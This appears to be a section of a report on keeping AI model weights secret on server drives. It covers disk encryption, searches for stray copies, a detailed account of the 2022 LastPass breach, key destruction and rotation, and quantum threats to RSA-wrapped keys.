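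A local flash drive that reads 7 GB per second would supply the model in 71 seconds. With eight GPUs per server at $2 per GPU-hour, the extra three minutes of idle time cost a trivial $800 or so per full restart. If shared storage delivered only 50 GB per second, loading would take almost three hours and cost about $44,000. The servers can avoid most of that by passing the model to one another over the network, much as Meta's GPU servers share cached data from memory.

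Removing the drives is therefore a good choice for inference if the lab has fast storage or can share copies between servers. It is less suitable for training because it rules out fast local checkpoints like those of FlashNext-RL.

Turning off swap and crash dumps is easy but makes faults harder to deal with. Without swap, a server that runs out of memory has to kill a program instead of slowing down. FlashNext-RL's developers stop the training program when free memory falls below a set margin, so that the operating system does not choose which program to kill. Without dumps, engineers may need to reproduce a crash to find its cause, which is expensive if the crash happens only once a week on thousands of GPUs. A compromise is to allow dumps only on an encrypted disk with a key from the key management service, and to delete them after a few days.

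These settings also tend to drift, because an engineer who turns on dumps to investigate a fault may forget to turn them off, and a new server may start from an old template. Software should check the settings on every server regularly and stop sending jobs to any server that fails.

### Searching for stray copies

At its second security level, RAND asks organizations either to prevent unapproved copies of the weights with technical controls or to search their networks regularly for such copies. At the third level, the weights may exist only in a few centrally managed places, and researchers cannot freely make more copies.

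A basic search looks for very large files and for the headers of common weight formats. It reads little from each drive and can run every night. A search for renamed or damaged files has to read each drive in full. At 5 GB per second, reading a 7.68 TB drive takes about 26 minutes and will slow the server's other work during that time.

Neither kind of search finds everything. Software that reads files will miss swap space and deleted data, and it cannot reach a server that is switched off or the spare blocks of a flash drive. A program that checks only headers can also miss weights inside compressed files and dumps.

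Deleting a copy from a flash drive may leave the data behind, so the lab still has to destroy the drive at the end of its life. Searching for copies is still useful because it identifies the program that made them, and the lab can fix that program before it writes copies to hundreds more drives.

### A second layer on every drive

Unlike all the remedies so far, encryption in the operating system's disk layer or in the drive itself does not depend on someone knowing where the weights go. It encrypts every block before it reaches the flash chips, whatever program sent it. Forgotten caches, half-written temporary files and dumps from unfamiliar debugging tools are therefore all stored as ciphertext, as are the stale copies left in spare blocks.

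Suppose a lab writes a million files that contain weights, and its programs fail to encrypt one in 100. That leaves 10,000 plaintext files. If disk encryption is missing from one drive in 200, the expected number of files that reach a drive in readable form falls to

10,000 ÷ 200 = 50.

This holds only if the two faults are independent. If one outdated server template turns off both kinds of encryption, the second layer adds nothing on servers built from that template. RAND's third level calls for two independent security layers, each of which should hold even if an attacker has completely defeated the other, and testers must test each one separately. For encryption, this means different software and different keys. A lab can test the disk layer by writing a dummy file with a recognizable pattern and no application encryption, then removing the drive and searching its raw contents for the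 pattern.

Disk encryption cannot replace encryption in the application, because a researcher who copies a file to an unencrypted machine creates a plaintext copy there.

The second layer, disk encryption in the operating system, has modest drawbacks. It uses some processor time, which a lab should measure on servers that write checkpoints every few minutes. Someone also has to manage a key for every drive. If servers fetch those keys over the network when they start, a failure of the key service can keep them from restarting.

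The layer should cover every drive in the building, including the small boot drives that administrators tend to assume hold only the operating system. Logs, dumps and home directories often end up on these drives by default. When one of them leaves, the lab can destroy its disk key immediately, because no other drive depends on that key.

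## LastPass: encrypted backups stolen and keys taken separately

In August and September 2022 a thief copied the encrypted customer backups of LastPass, which stores people's passwords. Although no drive left a building, LastPass was in the same position as a lab that has sold an encrypted drive, because a stranger had the ciphertext and LastPass could not get it back. The thief took one of the keys from an engineer. Customers had chosen the others, and investigators believe that thieves were still guessing them three years later.

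The fullest account is the *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. It relies heavily on what LastPass told the ICO.

### Two intrusions

LastPass kept its backups in Amazon's cloud storage and encrypted them with a backup key that it managed itself. To download and read them, a thief needed three things:

- an access key, which is a credential for Amazon's cloud;
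- the backup key, which LastPass stored in encrypted form in a source code repository;
- the key that decrypts the backup key.

The backup key served as a data key, and the third key served as a wrapping key. Four senior engineers kept the wrapping key in their LastPass work vaults. According to LastPass, as reported by My TechDecisions, the only other source of the key was a separate system that coordinated the backups.

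In the first intrusion, the thief took over a developer's laptop and copied 14 of about 200 code repositories. These contained the encrypted backup key and, like the repositories of many AI companies, plaintext credentials. An automatic alert exposed the intrusion on August 11. LastPass replaced the plaintext credentials and, between August 16 and 18, its Amazon access keys. It believed that the backup key was safe because the wrapping key was stored elsewhere.

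On August 12, however, an attacker had broken into the home computer of one of the four engineers through an outdated version of Plex, a program for streaming films. The attacker captured a master password by recording the engineer's keystrokes. The password opened both the engineer's personal vault and the work vault, because LastPass let employees link the two. The attacker used a stolen browser cookie to get past the second login step, opened the work vault on August 19, 20 and 22, and took the wrapping key and a working access key.

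The copying lasted from August 19 to September 22. Amazon's monitoring first raised an alert about this second intrusion on October 15, more than three weeks after the thief had finished copying the backups. LastPass and its sister company were unsure who should respond, so LastPass's security team did not hear of the alert until November 2.

Replacing the access keys did not stop the attacker, who found a current one in the vault. If LastPass had also re-encrypted the backups under a new key by August 18, the stolen backup key would have been useless, and the attacker would have had to get back into the code repositories to find the new one.

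Someone who buys a retired drive starts in a better position than the LastPass thief did after the first intrusion. With ordinary envelope encryption, the drive holds both the ciphertext and the wrapped data key, so the buyer lacks only the wrapping key.

### Which key protected which data

| Data in the backups | What encrypted it | What the thief could read |
|---|---|---|
| Names, email and billing addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses | The backup key | Everything |
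| Addresses of websites saved in vaults | The backup key | Everything |
| Usernames, passwords and notes in personal vaults | The backup key, and a key derived from the customer's master password | Nothing without the master password |
| The same data for business users who log in through their employer | The backup key, and a key that combines two parts | Nothing without the second part |

The thief got the email addresses of 1,631,410 people in the UK and the encrypted vaults of 1,216,107. Worldwide, the backups contained roughly 30 million vaults, according to TRM Labs' *TRM Traces Stolen Crypto from 2022 LastPass Breach*.

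The inner layer of encryption survived the loss of the outer one because LastPass never had the master passwords, so nobody could steal them from its engineers. A lab that encrypts its checkpoints twice gets the same benefit only if different people and systems control the two keys.

The business accounts show how a lab could lose that benefit. *LastPass breach update* (2023) explains that one part of each key was unprotected in the stolen backups. The other part was the same for everyone at a company, and any employee could extract it. A thief who compromised one employee could therefore open their colleagues' vaults without guessing any passwords.

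### Thefts from the stolen vaults

Many customers had stored the private keys to their cryptocurrency in their vaults, and anyone who has those keys can move the money. On January 30, 2024, a San Francisco resident reported losing about $150 million of the currency XRP, the largest theft that investigators have linked to the breach. Protos' *Ripple’s Chris Larsen lost $150M in XRP after LastPass hack* identifies the victim as Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the payments company Ripple.

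Federal agents had recovered about $23.6 million by February 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Forfeiture* (2025). The complaint does not name the password manager, but its dates for the breaches match LastPass's. The agents found no sign of intrusion on the devices with access to the vault. The FBI had seen the same pattern in other thefts, so the agents concluded that the thieves had used the stolen vault data.

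That reasoning is plausible but indirect. The agents' analysis of the devices was preliminary, and the colleague who managed the wallets said that the vault had a "long, unique password," which should have been hard to guess. But some older LastPass accounts had much weaker settings for turning a password into a key, which might explain how thieves opened a vault with a good password.

ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach* reports investigator ZachXBT's finding that thieves took a further $12.38 million from LastPass users on December 16 and 17, 2024. TRM Labs, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, followed more than $28 million stolen in late 2024 and early 2025, and another $7 million from a wave of thefts it identified in September 2025. The $28 million may include the December thefts, so adding the figures could count some money twice.

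In November 2025 the ICO wrote that it had seen no evidence that anyone had read the vaults' encrypted contents. This is weak evidence that the contents stayed secret, because thieves guess passwords on their own computers, where LastPass cannot detect the attempts.

The ICO fined LastPass £1,228,283 on November 20, 2025, less than half of the £2,696,745 it had proposed in May. It objected to engineers opening work vaults on personal devices and to the linked accounts. It did not count the theft of the encrypted vault contents when assessing how serious the breach was, because it considered them unusable.

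In the United States, LastPass agreed to pay at least $8.2 million, plus up to $16.25 million to reimburse stolen cryptocurrency, according to Bloomberg Government's *LastPass Agrees to Reimburse Crypto in Data Breach Settlement* (2025). The plaintiffs asked a court for preliminary approval of the settlement on December 23, 2025. LastPass denies wrongdoing. A Canadian court approved a separate settlement of US$3 million, according to Silvestre's *Canadians have days left to claim up to $500* (2026).

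### Guessable passwords and random keys

LastPass turned each master password into a 256-bit AES key by running it through a hash function 100,100 times by default. A thief has to repeat that work for every guess. Suppose a thief has 1,000 graphics cards and each tests 100,000 passwords per second. Together they would get through a list of a billion common passwords in

10⁹ ÷ (1,000 × 100,000) = 10 seconds.

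Trying every combination of eight random keyboard characters would take about two years, and twelve random characters would take about 170 million.

LastPass told customers in December 2022 that guessing a password that followed its default settings would take "millions of years." It added that "there are no recommended actions that you need to take at this time." The estimate is reasonable for twelve random characters, but people seldom choose random passwords when they have to remember them.

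The calculation mixes each customer's username into the key, so a thief must attack every vault separately. Spending ten seconds on each of 30 million vaults would take nearly ten years. But the website addresses were readable, so thieves could start with customers who had saved a login for a cryptocurrency exchange. Similarly, a thief could use readable file headers to identify which drives hold the weights of a large model.

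LastPass has since raised the default to 600,000 rounds, which makes each guess six times slower. The stolen copies still have the old setting.

Model weights differ from LastPass vaults here if the lab generates its keys properly. A random 256-bit data key does not come from a password, so a thief cannot find it with a list of common passwords, and there are too many possible keys to try them all. The thief would have to steal the key, as the LastPass thief did with the backup key.

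The lab is worse off in another respect, because it can do less to limit the damage after a theft. LastPass customers who heard about the breach could make the old vault nearly worthless by changing the stored passwords and moving any cryptocurrency to a new wallet. A lab cannot change the weights in a thief's copy, which keeps working even after the lab trains a new model.

### Changing keys after the drive has gone

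A drive that leaves the facility with a checkpoint on it holds the weights encrypted with a data key, D, and a copy of D encrypted with a wrapping key, W. Nothing the lab later does to its own systems changes the data on that drive.

| What the lab does after the drive leaves | What would still make the drive readable |
|---|---|
| Changes the credentials for its key management service | W or D |
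| Adopts a new wrapping key, W₂, and keeps W for old files | W or D |
| Rewraps D under W₂ and destroys every copy of W | D, which the lab still uses and can unwrap with W₂ |
| Re-encrypts its own checkpoint with a new data key, then destroys every copy of W and D | Only a break of the encryption itself |

Many organizations count the practice in the second row as key rotation. It limits how much new data a stolen key exposes, but it doesn't protect the data on a drive that has already left the facility. "Every copy" in the last two rows includes copies in HSM backups.

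The measure in the third row is enough for most drives, because a thief who breaks into the lab and gets D could probably take the weights at the same time. It is weaker if D has been in the memory of thousands of servers, because D could leak from one of them long after the drive was sold. Re-encrypting the checkpoint removes that risk. At the speed Zhu and colleagues measured, a single process would need a little over an hour to decrypt and re-encrypt 14 TB, if the storage could keep up. If the lab no longer needs a checkpoint, it can destroy both keys.

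LastPass worked out how it lost its keys, but Microsoft could not work out how a Chinese group that it calls Storm-0558 obtained a Microsoft signing key from 2016. In 2023, the group used the key to forge login tokens and read email at more than 20 organizations, including the US State and Commerce departments.

In September 2023 Microsoft said the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, which engineers had moved from an isolated network to a less protected one for debugging. In March 2024 it corrected this, saying it had not found a crash dump that contained the key, but it still thought the key had left the secure network through an operational error.

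Microsoft could stop the forgeries by making its servers reject the key, even without knowing how it had leaked. No server can block a stolen decryption key, because the thief can use it on their own computer. If a lab discovered that someone had stolen a wrapping key but could not tell when, it would have to assume that every drive it had ever released under that key was readable.

### How long the key must stay secret

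A hard disk in a cupboard can remain readable for a decade or more, but flash memory without power slowly loses the charge that stores its data. The industry standard for server flash drives requires them to keep data for only three months at 40°C once they reach the end of their rated life.

A lab should not count on this, because a thief can copy the ciphertext as soon as the drive arrives. Reading a 20 TB hard disk at 200 megabytes per second takes about 28 hours, and the thief can then keep the copy indefinitely.

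The protection therefore has to last as long as the weights matter. For a model that could help someone build a weapon, that period is much harder to predict than the year or two that a commercial lead lasts. It might end when anyone can download an equally capable model, because a thief would then gain little by stealing this one.

Suppose a wrapping key has a 2 percent chance of leaking each year, which is an assumed figure. The chance that it leaks within n years is

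1 − 0.98ⁿ,

or 4 percent over two years and 18 percent over ten. Destroying the key when the drive leaves ends this risk, provided that nobody has already copied it. The thefts linked to LastPass were still going on three years after the breach, so a lab has good reason to destroy old keys even for models it expects to become obsolete soon.

### Quantum computers and wrapped keys

Attackers will also get better computers over time. AES-256 should survive even a large quantum computer, because Grover's algorithm would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find the key. Mathematicians proved in the 1990s that no quantum algorithm can do much better at a search in which each wrong guess reveals nothing about the right answer, so a much faster attack would have to exploit a weakness in AES itself.

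RSA, which some systems use to wrap data keys, has a structure that a quantum computer can exploit. Its public key includes a number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key and unwrap the data key. Shor's algorithm finds them by looking for a repeating pattern. For N = 15, take the powers of 7 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 15:

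7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, 1, …

The pattern repeats every four steps. Half of four is two, and 7² = 49. The numbers on either side of 49 give the two prime factors of 15, since 48 shares the factor 3 with 15 and 50 shares the factor 5.

For a 2,048-bit N, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to use this approach, but a large quantum computer could find the pattern's length efficiently. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that this would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025 Gidney cut the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week, still far more qubits than any machine had at the time. Longer RSA keys help little, because the quantum computer's work grows only modestly with key length.

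Wrapping with elliptic curves has the same weakness. The program creates a temporary key pair for each data key and stores the temporary public key next to the wrapped result. A variant of Shor's algorithm can compute a private key from its public key, so a thief with the drive and the lab's public key could recover the data key.

Public-key wrapping also undermines cryptographic erase. After a lab destroys an RSA private key, the public key may still exist in certificates, configuration files and other people's records, and a quantum computer could use it to recalculate the private key. The erase therefore holds only until someone can break RSA. A random AES wrapping key doesn't have this problem, because once it is destroyed, nothing remains from which a thief could calculate it.

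The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for when to act. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the old encryption, and z the years until a quantum computer can break it. There is a problem if

x + y > z.

Nobody knows z, but NIST's draft transition plan of November 2024 would disallow RSA and elliptic curves for this purpose after 2035, nine years from the end of 2026. A lab that needs two years to change its wrapping method and wants ten years of secrecy needs twelve years in total, so if 2035 is the deadline, it is already late.

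The lab can easily protect new drives by wrapping its data keys with a 256-bit AES key in an HSM. If different parties need a public-key method, they can use ML-KEM, which was designed to resist quantum attacks and which NIST standardized in 2024. Drives that already hold RSA-wrapped keys are harder to fix. Rewriting the file headers may leave the old wrapped keys in a flash drive's spare blocks, and the lab can't rewrite headers on drives it has already sold. If the weights on an RSA-wrapped drive must stay secret into the late 2030s, the lab should destroy the drive instead of letting it leave the facility.
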